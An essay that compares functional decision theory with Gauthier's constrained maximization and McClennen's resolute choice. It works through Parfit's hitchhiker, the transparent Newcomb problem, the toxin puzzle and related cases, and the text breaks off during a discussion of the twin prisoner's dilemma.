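# Is functional decision theory just Gauthier's constrained maximization or McClennen's resolute choice?

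## The objection and the problem that all three theories address

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out functional decision theory (FDT), a theory of rational choice, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under FDT, an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision function wherever anyone computes or predicts it. This rule matters most when an agent gains if others can foresee that she will later do something that leaves her worse off, but she has no further reason to do it once the time comes.

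Philosophers had worked on such situations long before 2017. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), and Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), each argued that a rational agent may keep to a disposition or a plan even when breaking it would leave the agent better off. Critics of FDT therefore ask how much it adds to their theories and whether it faces the same difficulties.

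### Parfit's hitchhiker

The usual example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Yudkowsky and Soares put numbers on it. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver stops and offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The dollar amounts represent utility, so they already account for everything the agent cares about, including gratitude.

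Suppose she reaches the city. The two leading theories of rational choice both imply that she should not pay. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) calls this "the most auspicious action". The CDT agent reasons that the ride is over, so the only effect of paying now would be to lose $1,000. For the EDT agent, learning in the desert that she was going to pay would have been excellent news, because people who pay usually get the ride. In the city she already knows that she got it, so she would learn from having paid only that she was $1,000 poorer.

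The harm comes earlier, in the desert. An agent who can foresee that she won't pay once she reaches the city cannot honestly say that she will. The driver notices this 99 times in 100 and drives on without her. Both agents would gladly have signed a binding contract to pay if one had been available.

Now make the calculation beforehand, comparing an agent who would pay on arrival with one who would not. Assume that both tell the driver they will pay, and that the 99% holds for honest promises as well as for lies. The payer usually gets the ride and loses the fare, but one time in a hundred the driver takes her for a liar:

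0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.

The non-payer usually dies, and one time in a hundred she rides for nothing:

0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

Being a payer is better by $979,010. The payer still does better if the driver is much less accurate. If she is right with probability *p*, the payer can expect −$1,000*p* − $1,000,000(1 − *p*) and the non-payer −$1,000,000*p*, so the payer does better whenever *p* exceeds about 0.5003, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

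In the city, the agent correctly calculates that paying is worth −$1,000 and not paying is worth $0. That calculation ranks acts, given that she has arrived, whereas the earlier calculation ranks kinds of agent before the driver has decided anything. The disagreement is over which calculation should guide her at the cash machine.

### Three uses of one calculation

Gauthier defended constrained maximization, a disposition to cooperate with those one expects to cooperate, even where defecting would benefit one more. He judged a disposition by whether someone who held it could expect to do at least as well as with any alternative. His claim comes from a theory of morality, but McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, pointed out that it is logically independent of Gauthier's account of which cooperative schemes are fair. McClennen's own view, resolute choice, is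 that it can be rational to carry out an earlier plan that one would not choose afresh.

An agent following FDT asks which output of her decision function, in her current situation, would yield the best results, without referring to a standing disposition or an earlier plan. A driver who predicts her well has, in some sense, already computed that function. So when she imagines the function outputting "keep the money", she must also imagine the driver foreseeing this and leaving her behind.

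The figure of −$10,990 can support all three theories. For Gauthier it is roughly the value of a disposition to pay, for McClennen the value of a plan to pay, and for Yudkowsky and Soares the value of having a decision function that outputs "pay" in the city. The arithmetic doesn't favour any of these descriptions over the others. This is the strongest support for the objection, because if the case for FDT is that its followers leave the desert alive, that case had already been published by 1986.

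Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, groups Gauthier and McClennen with Christopher Meacham, whose "cohesive" decision theory of 2010 tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do given their initial beliefs. According to Greene, all three want to tie rationality more closely to success. On this view, if two agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the one whose way of deciding leaves her worse off can hardly be the more rational. Greene adds FDT to the group and finds that its motivations "seem to align perfectly" with Meacham's. But Greene also calls FDT a new form of success-first theory, and suggests that it may avoid a difficulty in Meacham's version, which requires the agent to assign probabilities to where in time she is before she has any evidence.

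### The transparent Newcomb problem

Parfit's story involves a promise and a debt to someone who saved the agent's life. To test whether these are what make the story persuasive, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with a case that has neither.

It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the original, an agent may take both a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, or she may take only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in B if and only if the prediction was that she would take only B. The CDT agent takes both boxes, since her choice cannot alter what is already in B. The EDT agent takes only B, since one-boxers can expect $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

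In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor has filled B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the case to Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), though Greene finds it in a paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper first published in 1978. If both boxes are full, the CDT agent takes both, as before. The EDT agent now does too, because she can already see the million and one-boxing would give her no further evidence that it is there. Most philosophers who have considered the case also think the agent should take both. The FDT agent leaves the $1,000.

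That looks odd, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one-boxing here is "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. The driver and the predictor each confer a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if they predict that the agent will give up $1,000 afterwards. One can check the claim of equivalence by setting out the payoffs, assuming that an agent who finds B empty at least takes the $1,000 in A.

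| What happens | Hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets the benefit and gives up $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent gets the benefit and keeps the $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent does not get the benefit | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Every figure on the right is $1,001,000 more than the figure on the left, and adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which option has the higher expected utility. An agent who would leave the $1,000 can expect $990,010 and one who would take it can expect $11,000, so the difference is again $979,010.

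Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are swayed by the framing. One story draws attention to death in the desert, and the other draws attention to money left in a box. Cheating a rescuer also feels like a betrayal, while outwitting a predictor does not. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions so easily swayed deserve little trust. That is fair, but it also undercuts the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay. A convinced two-boxer can accept that the two problems are equivalent and infer that, morality aside, the hitchhiker should keep her $1,000. The payoffs show only that anyone who judges by payoffs alone should either pay the driver and take one box, or refuse to pay and take both.

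Gauthier and McClennen may not judge that way, because the agent has no agreement with the predictor, and an agent who faces the problem without warning has had no chance to form a plan. Constrained maximization and resolute choice might therefore treat the two cases differently even though the numbers match.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to McClennen in a further argument for one-boxing. With advance notice, CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. Real commitments take foresight and often money, whereas FDT agents "simply act as they would have ideally precommitted to act". McClennen also wanted to spare agents the expense of binding themselves. If the two views differ here, it is because an FDT agent acts on the commitment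 she would have made and need not have actually made one.

### What the critics wrote and what the paper cites

The best-documented form of the objection comes from a referee. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, reviewed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. Schwarz published an edited list of six complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory* in 2018. The fifth is that FDT "closely resembles" both Gauthier's proposal in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory". Schwarz adds that both proposals arose from the same sort of cases as FDT, namely blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma against one's own twin. In that dilemma, each of two like-minded players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. "Neither is mentioned,"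 Schwarz writes, adding that it would be good to explain how FDT relates to them.

This is milder than a claim that the theories are identical, because Schwarz alleged only a resemblance and asked for an explanation. The complaint does not mention McClennen. The comparison with McClennen appears in less formal places, such as *Updateless decision theory and logical decision theory*, a short answer on a forum for effective altruists. According to its author, resolute choice seems to have "predated" the key ideas of updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT in which an agent judges policies by the probabilities she held before her latest observation.

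The complaint's main point holds for the public version of the paper, which does not compare FDT with the older theories. Schwarz reviewed a submitted manuscript, which may have differed. Yudkowsky and Soares have one sentence on the subject, which lists six works containing "ideas reminiscent of FDT". One of these is Gauthier's 1994 article "Assure and Threaten", but they do not say what it contains or how their view differs from it. They cite neither *Morals by Agreement* nor Fisher. McClennen's name is in the bibliography only because he co-edited the volume in which Gibbard and Harper's paper appeared.

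They cite only one work of Gauthier's, and it is an odd choice because, as Greene notes, he had by then retreated from his 1986 position to a narrower one. On the narrower view, following a plan is rational only if it leaves one better off than never having committed to the plan. The hitchhiker passes this test because paying the fare is better than dying in the desert, but someone who must carry out a failed threat at a loss does not.

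Yudkowsky (2010) discusses McClennen in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a manuscript on FDT's direct predecessor. He takes up a 1985 paper in which McClennen describes a game for two players, Row and Column. Row moves first. One of Column's two replies gives Column more whatever Row does. Row foresees that reply and plays safe, so each gets 2. If Row could count on the other reply, Row would get 4 and Column 3. Row is in the same position as the driver in the hitchhiker problem. Column could pay for a device that forces Column to give this other reply, and might end up with, say, 2.8. McClennen's resolute agent gives the same reply without the cost of the device. Yudkowsky accepts that this is an improvement, but adds that "it is better still to have no need of resoluteness". An agent has no need of it if it decides by a procedure that gives the same answer whenever the agent runs it. The manuscript's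 bibliography has no entry for Gauthier.

Levinstein and Soares later defended FDT in a peer-reviewed paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). It covers the older literature about as briefly as the 2017 paper does. The version on MIRI's website cites Gauthier's 1994 article, along with works by Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn, as a source of "related ideas".

### Three separate charges

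Someone who calls FDT "just" constrained maximization or resolute choice may mean one of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

One objection is that FDT is not new. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that philosophers have long known that an agent can do better than both CDT and EDT. They say their contribution is "a single simple decision rule" that lets her do so without special adjustments for each problem. Showing that Gauthier also wanted agents to prosper would not refute that claim, so the critic has to find the rule, or something that amounts to it, in the earlier work.

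Another claim is that FDT gives the same verdicts as the other two theories. Their agreement about the hitchhiker is weak evidence for this, since all three theories are meant to handle cases like it. A single clear case in which an FDT agent must act differently from a resolute or constrained one would refute the claim.

The remaining charge is that FDT has the same faults, and it could be true even if the other two were false. Whether it is true depends on the objection. Some of Gauthier's critics deny that a rational disposition makes the resulting acts rational, and it is not obvious that this objection applies to FDT, which has no separate step from disposition to act. But the objection that nobody should pay $1,000 for a ride she has already had counts against every theory on which she should pay.

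## How constrained maximization and resolute choice work

Gauthier developed constrained maximization for bargains that benefit both parties but that each could gain by breaking. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act that is best for him, so he breaks the bargain when his turn comes. A constrained maximizer keeps it if she expects the other party to keep it too and expects the outcome to be nearly fair and nearly optimal. Otherwise, she also chooses the act that is best for her. An outcome is optimal if no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Gauthier judges fairness by his own bargaining principle, which requires the largest concession anyone makes, relative to what that person could have claimed, to be as small as possible.

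The two kinds of agent often behave alike. When people expect to deal with each other many times, a straightforward maximizer may cooperate too, to protect his later gains. McClennen points to the last round of a finite series, where the straightforward maximizer has no later gains to protect and defects. A constrained maximizer still cooperates in that round if she expects the other player to cooperate.

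### Gauthier's calculation

In chapter VI of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier calculates which disposition does better in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, and being exploited is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth *u*″ to each player, and mutual defection is worth a lower amount, *u*′. A share *r* of the population consists of constrained maximizers.

If everyone could read everyone else's disposition, straightforward maximizers would always get *u*′, because nobody would cooperate with them. Constrained maximizers would get *u*″ from one another and *u*′ from everyone else, so they would do better on average whenever *r* was above zero. Gauthier thinks this is unrealistic and assumes translucency, meaning that others can detect one's disposition better than chance but not perfectly. Two things can then go wrong for a constrained maximizer. She and another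 of her kind may fail to recognise each other, in which case both defect. Or she may take a straightforward maximizer for a cooperator while he sees what she is and exploits her. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one exploits her. The constrained maximizer can then expect

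*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′

and the straightforward maximizer

*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

Both sums start from *u*′, the payoff when nobody cooperates. The constrained maximizer adds the gain from cooperating in a fraction *rp* of her encounters, and loses *u*′ in the fraction (1 − *r*)*q* in which someone exploits her. The straightforward maximizer adds the gain from exploiting others in a fraction *rq* of his encounters.

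Suppose that *u*″ is 2/3 and *u*′ is 1/3, that the proportion of constrained maximizers, *r*, is 1/2, and that *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.15. The constrained maximizer can expect 0.333 + 0.100 − 0.025, or about 0.408, and the straightforward maximizer 0.333 + 0.050, or about 0.383. This small advantage is lost if *q* rises to 0.25, when the figures become 0.392 and 0.417. With these payoffs, the constrained maximizer does better only if *p*/*q* is greater than (1 + *r*)/*r*, so in an evenly divided population *p* must be more than three times *q*. In the original example *p* is four times *q*, so the constrained maximizer does better only if constrained maximizers make up more than a third of the population. Gauthier granted that constraint would bring no advantage in a world of straightforward maximizers.

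The calculation treats *r* as fixed, as though the others had no choice to make. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that the calculation applies only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, and that two rational actors who confront each other would both choose constraint only under "very demanding assumptions". This seriously limits a theory about what rational people would agree to.

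Nothing so far conflicts with CDT. The agent acquires a disposition, and other people detect it, which causes them to treat her better or worse. A follower of CDT who could choose her own disposition would make the same calculation and, with the original figures, choose constraint. She disagrees with Gauthier only when the time comes to keep the bargain.

### From the disposition to the act

When the time comes to keep the bargain, the disposition has already secured the other party's cooperation, and breaking the bargain would yield more utility. To show that keeping it is rational, Gauthier needs the further premise that a choice is rational if and only if it expresses a rational disposition. Haji (1989), in *The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma*, separates this premise from the calculation and argues that even if both succeed, they show only that keeping the bargain is rational by Gauthier's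 new principle. Gauthier had set out to ground morality in the ordinary idea that rational people maximize utility. Darwall (2022) describes the same step as moving from the claim that a theory is rational to accept to the claim that it is correct.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defends the step with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone. The farmer will retire to Florida after the harvest, so his reputation no longer matters to him, and he has no feelings for his neighbour. She will help him only if she believes he will help her in return. He is a poor liar, so, like the hitchhiker, he needs to give a sincere assurance, and he cannot give one if he believes he will have sufficient reason not to keep it. If rational people always choose what is best for them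 from the moment of choice onward, he cannot give that assurance and will harvest alone.

Gauthier argues that returning the help is rational for the farmer, not just something he would benefit from falsely believing to be rational. A comforting illusion can be useful and still be false, because truth is a standard for beliefs however people reach them. Gauthier sees no reason to think that single acts have a similar standard. Instead he assesses ways of deliberating by how well they serve the agent's aim that her life go as well as possible, counting the opportunities they open up as well as the acts they lead to. A farmer who deliberates in a way that leads him to return help can get help in the first place. Gauthier concludes that both this way of deliberating and the acts it selects are rational.

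This will not persuade anyone who thinks that acts have their own standard, which is their consequences from now on. Gauthier admits that this view is consistent, but he objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own aim. He thinks we should not accept that if an alternative account is available.

### The revised test

The same article contains the narrower test that Gauthier retreated to, which is that keeping a commitment must leave the agent better off than if she had never made it. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, contrasts this with Gauthier's earlier theory, which held that an agent should act on a commitment if making it maximized her expected utility.

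Gauthier arrived at the revised test after rejecting two simpler ones: that a rational agent keeps every sincere promise, and that she keeps only the promises it was rational to make. The first fails because she may have promised to meet someone at a time when she needs to prepare for an important interview. To see why the second fails, suppose she offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. The offer was a mistake, but if she paid only when she judged her offer the best possible, nobody would have reason to trade with her. If the object is worth $100 to her, paying leaves her no worse off than if she had made no offer, whereas keeping the promise to meet would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

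So she should pay for the object, since breaking even is enough to pass the test, but she need not keep the promise to meet. When a commitment fails the test, she ignores it and does whatever is now best. That may still be what she promised, for instance if it protects her reputation.

The farmer passes the test, as the hitchhiker does, because harvesting together is better for him than harvesting alone. Gauthier also applies the test to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A donor who is a shrewd judge of intentions will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if he believes that she sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and the donor does not care whether she drinks it. Kavka thought that drinking it could not be rational, since by morning she either has the money or doesn't. Gauthier thinks that she should drink it, because a million dollars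 and a day's illness are better than neither.

Threats fail the test. Suppose that two farmers share a lane, and the one who lives further along it stops helping to maintain it because he knows the other needs it anyway. The other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane, which he likes less than maintaining it alone, as he would have done if he had never made the threat. Any threat in Gauthier's sense has a similar problem, because it commits the agent to an act that would leave her worse off than giving in. She has to honour an assurance after it has brought her the benefit, but she has to carry out a threat only when it has failed to do so. Since the farmer could not rationally carry out his threat, he cannot sincerely make it. Gauthier acknowledged that this argument undercut the defence of nuclear deterrence he had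 given in the 1980s.

The test also rules out some assurances that look like good bets. In a variant of the harvest story, the farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If the two help each other, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and he will know which before his turn to help. Before he knows, giving an unconditional assurance and keeping it has an expected value of 6.4 for him. But if he is unlucky, keeping it leaves him with 0, which is worse than the 5 he would have had without it, so on the revised test he should break it. The only assurance he can give is therefore that he will help if he is lucky. His neighbour gets 10 if they help each other, 0 if only she helps, and 9 if she does not help him. The conditional assurance is worth only 8 to her, so she refuses it and he gets 5. Someone who followed the earlier theory could have given the unconditional assurance.

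Gauthier softens this result by applying the test to policies. A firm may retaliate at a loss against a competitor's price cut if its policy of retaliating has left it better off than it would have been without one. A policy of keeping risky assurances might pass in the same way. He still excludes "apocalyptic" threats, which would be so disastrous to carry out that no policy could make up for them. Whether an act is rational can therefore depend on whether it is considered alone or as part of a policy. Parfit (2001) also points out that, on this view, past benefits can make it rational to act on a disposition that has since become disastrous.

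### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

McClennen starts with a single agent whose preferences may change between when she makes a plan and when she has to carry it out. Suppose a woman who has to work tomorrow is deciding in the afternoon whether to go to a party. If she goes, she will have to choose at ten o'clock whether to leave, and she will value the possible outcomes differently then than she does in the afternoon.

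| Outcome | Value in the afternoon | Value at ten o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 5 | 4 |
| Goes and leaves early | 8 | 6 |
| Goes and stays late | 2 | 7 |

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best in the afternoon without asking whether she will follow it. She goes to the party intending to leave early, but at ten she prefers to stay, so she gets the outcome she ranked lowest in the afternoon. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she would stay late, so she rules out leaving early, compares staying home (5) with staying late (2), and stays home. A resolute chooser goes to the party and leaves early as planned.

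The naive and the sophisticated chooser both accept separability, which requires a person to make each choice in a sequence as if the sequence began there. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* illustrates it with the naive chooser, whom McClennen also calls myopic. At ten o'clock, both choosers would consider only the options ahead of them and stay, but the sophisticated chooser predicts this in advance. The resolute chooser rejects separability, because her earlier plan gives her a reason to leave. She might have stayed at the same party if she had no plan.

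At ten o'clock she values staying late at 7 and leaving at only 6, so McClennen has to explain why she should keep to the plan. His answer is that if she were not resolute, she would have expected to stay late and so would not have gone, and even at ten she values staying at home at only 4. Compared with sophisticated choice, resolute choice raises the value of the evening from 5 to 8 by her afternoon preferences and from 4 to 6 by her later ones. Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that McClennen wants a plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when she acts on it. Keeping to plans saves resources that she values at both times, such as those she would otherwise use to bind herself. If she valued leaving early at only 3 at ten o'clock, this defence would fail, because the plan would benefit her earlier self but leave her later self worse off than staying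 at home.

A simpler defence would be that some people like to act consistently. McClennen rejects this as ad hoc, and Piper agrees, because whether someone has such a preference is arbitrary. But the appeal to both selves can also be disputed. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that attempts to show that resisting temptation is rational fail if the agent's choices are judged by her preferences over outcomes. If they are judged by her more basic desires, her preference at ten o'clock may misrepresent those desires. She can then leave early for that reason, and except in a special case she does not need the argument about plans.

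### Resolute choice and expected utility

McClennen also used resolute choice to defend people whose preferences violate expected utility theory, which requires an agent to rank gambles by the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Suppose someone prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, but prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Many people find both preferences natural. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 0.33 × *u*($2,500) is greater than 0.34 × *u*($2,400). Dividing both sides by 0.34 gives 33/34 × *u*($2,500) greater than *u*($2,400), which contradicts the second preference.

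The usual argument against such preferences turns the choice into a sequence. The agent has a 34% chance of getting to choose between $2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise gets nothing. Before she knows whether she will get to choose, she prefers a plan to gamble, because it gives her a 33% chance of $2,500. But if she does get to choose, she will want the certain $2,400. A sophisticated chooser who foresees this might pay $10 in advance to bind herself to the gamble. Whatever happens, she then has $10 less than if she had gambled without paying.

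Thoma observes that arguments of this kind usually assume that sophisticated choice is plausible, which McClennen does not accept. A resolute chooser plans to gamble, does so if she gets the chance, and keeps her $10. She can also defend this at the moment of choice, since she would rather gamble for free than have paid to take the same gamble. The argument therefore shows only that an agent should not combine these preferences with separability, and McClennen gives up separability.

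### How McClennen distinguished his view from Gauthier's

MacIntosh describes Gauthier's theory as calling some "counter-preferential" actions rational. On this description, the constrained maximizer acts against her preferences for the sake of an earlier commitment. In the 1988 article, McClennen denies that the resolute chooser does the same. He writes that a rational agent never acts against the preferences she has among actions at the time of choice, so it is "perhaps misleading" to call her a constrained maximizer. At ten o'clock the resolute chooser prefers to leave, given her plan, whereas the values of 7 and 6 in the table rank the outcomes without regard to that plan.

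This spares McClennen from having to say that it can be rational to do what one would prefer not to do, but he has to explain how it can be rational for preferences to depend on an earlier plan. He acknowledges that many preferences that vary with context seem irrational, and cites research by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on how the framing of a choice affects people's decisions. But he argues that some of these preferences are useful and therefore rational. This defense relies on the benefits of planning, so the argument about preferences cannot replace the argument that both selves gain.

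The two theories also differ in what they require of an agent when she acts. In 1986 Gauthier assessed the disposition in advance and counted an act as rational if it came from a rational disposition. McClennen requires that the agent still be able to defend the plan when she carries it out, which is closer to Gauthier's 1994 test. If the tests are that similar, resolute choice should not support carrying out a failed threat either, because by then the agent would have been better off with no plan to retaliate. But Gauthier sets aside cases in which someone reasonably changes her mind because her values have changed, whereas changing preferences are central to McClennen's account.

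Gauthier and McClennen also differ on cooperation with other people. Gauthier's constrained maximizer has to work out whether the other person is also a constrained maximizer. McClennen argues that people who know each other to be rational should cooperate because each of them gains by it. He insists that this is a standard of individual rationality, not one that puts the group first.

Both theories normally refer to a disposition the agent acquired or a plan she adopted in the past. But Piper quotes a footnote from McClennen's 1990 book in which he allows that an agent who never made a resolution might still consider what she would have resolved if she had thought about the matter. Piper argues that resolute choice implies this possibility once one separates resolute choice from the practical benefits of planning, but McClennen resists separating the two. An agent who reasoned from a hypothetical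 resolution could leave the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem even if she had never heard of the predictor before.

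## What functional decision theory adds, and where the verdicts differ

An agent who acts on a resolution she never made needs some reason to think the predictor responded to it, because a hypothetical plan or disposition, unlike a real one, cannot leave traces that other people detect. The reason FDT gives is subjunctive dependence, a relation between systems that compute the same function.

### Two calculators

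Yudkowsky and Soares explain the relation with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, an observer can be fairly sure that the other does too, even though no signal passes between them. The calculators may have a common history, but their agreement does not require one, since two species at opposite ends of the universe could each discover arithmetic and build a machine that gives the same answer.

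Two things can match by coincidence, without any subjunctive dependence between them. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. The one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one. Causal dependence, however, is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if the sum had come out differently.

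Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that ordinary causal models leave this relation out. In his example, calculators on Mars and Venus both compute 123 × 456, and an observer knows the exact initial state of each but has not done the multiplication. If she sees 56,088 on the Mars calculator, she will expect the same number on Venus. But on the usual reading of a causal diagram, she already knows all the causes of both displays, so seeing one should not change what she expects of the other. Yudkowsky concludes that the diagram needs a variable for the result of the computation, with arrows to both displays.

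In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's model of her are the two calculators. An FDT agent chooses as though she were setting the variable that both depend on.

### The equation

An agent's model of her situation includes her beliefs, *P*, and a diagram of what depends on what, *G*. She then makes an observation, *x*. To compare her options, she uses an operation called "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable by hand, updates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest alone. A CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act. An FDT agent sets *F*ₓ, the variable in her model that stands for the output of her own decision function when she has observed *x*:

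FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* in *A* of E(*V* | do(*F*ₓ = *a*)).

*A* is the set of available acts, *V* is the value of the outcome, and E is the expected value. For each act, the agent imagines her function outputting it and works out how well things would go on average. She then performs the act that does best.

CDT and FDT agents also use what they observe differently. A CDT agent discards every possibility that the observation rules out, whereas an FDT agent uses the observation only to pick which variable to set. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the FDT agent sees that box B is full, so she sets the variable for her output on seeing a full box. If she imagines that output being "take both boxes", she must also imagine that B is probably empty, so she takes only B and leaves the $1,000. Someone choosing between two dispositions in advance would make the same comparison, but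 the FDT agent makes it after seeing the million.

The equation doesn't refer to any earlier time, so an FDT agent needs neither a plan nor a previously cultivated disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents "can simply adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly". Their wording is close to Gauthier's, but an FDT agent chooses the act directly and does not need his premise about rational dispositions.

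### Acts and policies

Dispositions and plans cover many circumstances, while the equation selects one act for one observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. They mention this version only in two footnotes and say the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

It matters a great deal in those problems. Suppose someone copies an agent, makes the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, and randomly assigns one to be the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns her own role but cannot communicate with the other. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, she gets 4 and the other gets 0. The guard also gets a bonus of 1 whatever happens.

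The copy who learns that she is the guard sets the variable for her function's output given that observation. The inmate's act depends on a different variable, the function's output given the observation of being the inmate. Changing the first output need not change the second, because a function can give different outputs for different inputs. The guard therefore treats the inmate's act as fixed and defects, and the inmate does the same. Adding a common source for the two outputs to the diagram would not change this, because the "do" operation cuts the arrows leading into the variable it sets.

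Before learning her role, the agent could expect 3.5 from a policy of cooperating in both roles, 2.5 from cooperating in only one, and 1.5 from always defecting. She would therefore want to bind herself to cooperate rather than follow the published equation. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the correct decision theory "to endorse its own use" and criticise CDT for failing to do so. The objection does not affect the version they prefer, in which the agent chooses a policy and so settles what both copies do.

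That version looks more like McClennen's theory, because a policy resembles a plan for every contingency. But resoluteness requires a plan that the agent has already adopted. Updateless choice specifies only the standpoint from which to judge policies, and an agent can first take that standpoint after the observation, even if she had no earlier plan.

### Six cases

Comparing the three theories requires some extrapolation, because Gauthier's rule concerns bargains and McClennen's concerns plans. The table uses the version of FDT in which the agent chooses policies.

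| Case | FDT | Constrained maximization | Resolute choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a prediction made before the agent's birth | Take one box if the predictor modelled her decision function | No reason to take one box | No reason to take one box |
| Twin in another room | Cooperate | Cooperate if she expects the twin to | Cooperate if each knows the other to be rational |
| Unconditional cooperator | Defect | Cooperate | No reason to cooperate |
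| Gym, with no plan made | Go | No verdict of its own | No actual plan to keep |
| Counterfactual mugging, random coin | Pay | Pay on the 1986 view, refuse on the 1994 test | Refuse, unless she would otherwise have paid to bind herself |
| Counterfactual mugging, mathematical coin | Depends on the starting beliefs | As with the random coin | As with the random coin |

Gauthier's calculation works because other people detect a disposition and then treat its owner better. If the predictor collected all the data before the agent existed, no disposition or plan that the agent acquires can influence the prediction. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) make the corresponding point about CDT in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* If the predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT favours taking both boxes when the choice is evaluated at any later time,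 even long before it is made. An FDT agent takes one box if the predictor worked out what her decision function would output, no matter when that happened. One could reach the same verdict by judging dispositions or plans by what they are evidence for, but that would abandon Gauthier's causal account.

The same case arises for Fisher's theory. In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher tries to repair problems in Gauthier's version of the view. Fisher assesses dispositions at a "critical point", roughly the last natural opportunity to shape them before the choice. One objection is that this point comes too late if the prediction was made before the agent was born. A defender can move the point back to before the predictor filled the boxes, and treat the physical processes that later produced the agent as having dispositions of their own. That gives the desired verdict, but the critical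 point is then no longer an opportunity for anyone to shape the agent's own dispositions, and the theory needs a rule for when to move it.

Choosing the best disposition also leads to a regress, because the agent must already have a way of choosing, and one can ask whether that way is itself the best. FDT's predecessor avoids the extra step because its agent chooses well without first selecting a disposition.

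Schwarz uses a similar case against FDT. A woman is deciding whether to have children, which she knows would make her miserable. She would rather exist in misery than not exist, and she has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT favoured remaining childless, her father would probably have done so and she would not exist, so FDT tells her to have children. But a disposition to remain childless would give her a better life, since acquiring it could not undo her birth. One commenter replied that the father's choice cannot have been the same, because his existence did not depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that the case requires only that she have reason to believe it was the same. If Schwarz is right, FDT can require an agent to sacrifice something for a benefit that no disposition of her own could bring about.

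Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her twin, who reason in the same way and choose separately. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An FDT agent treats her own reasoning and her twin's as one function, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

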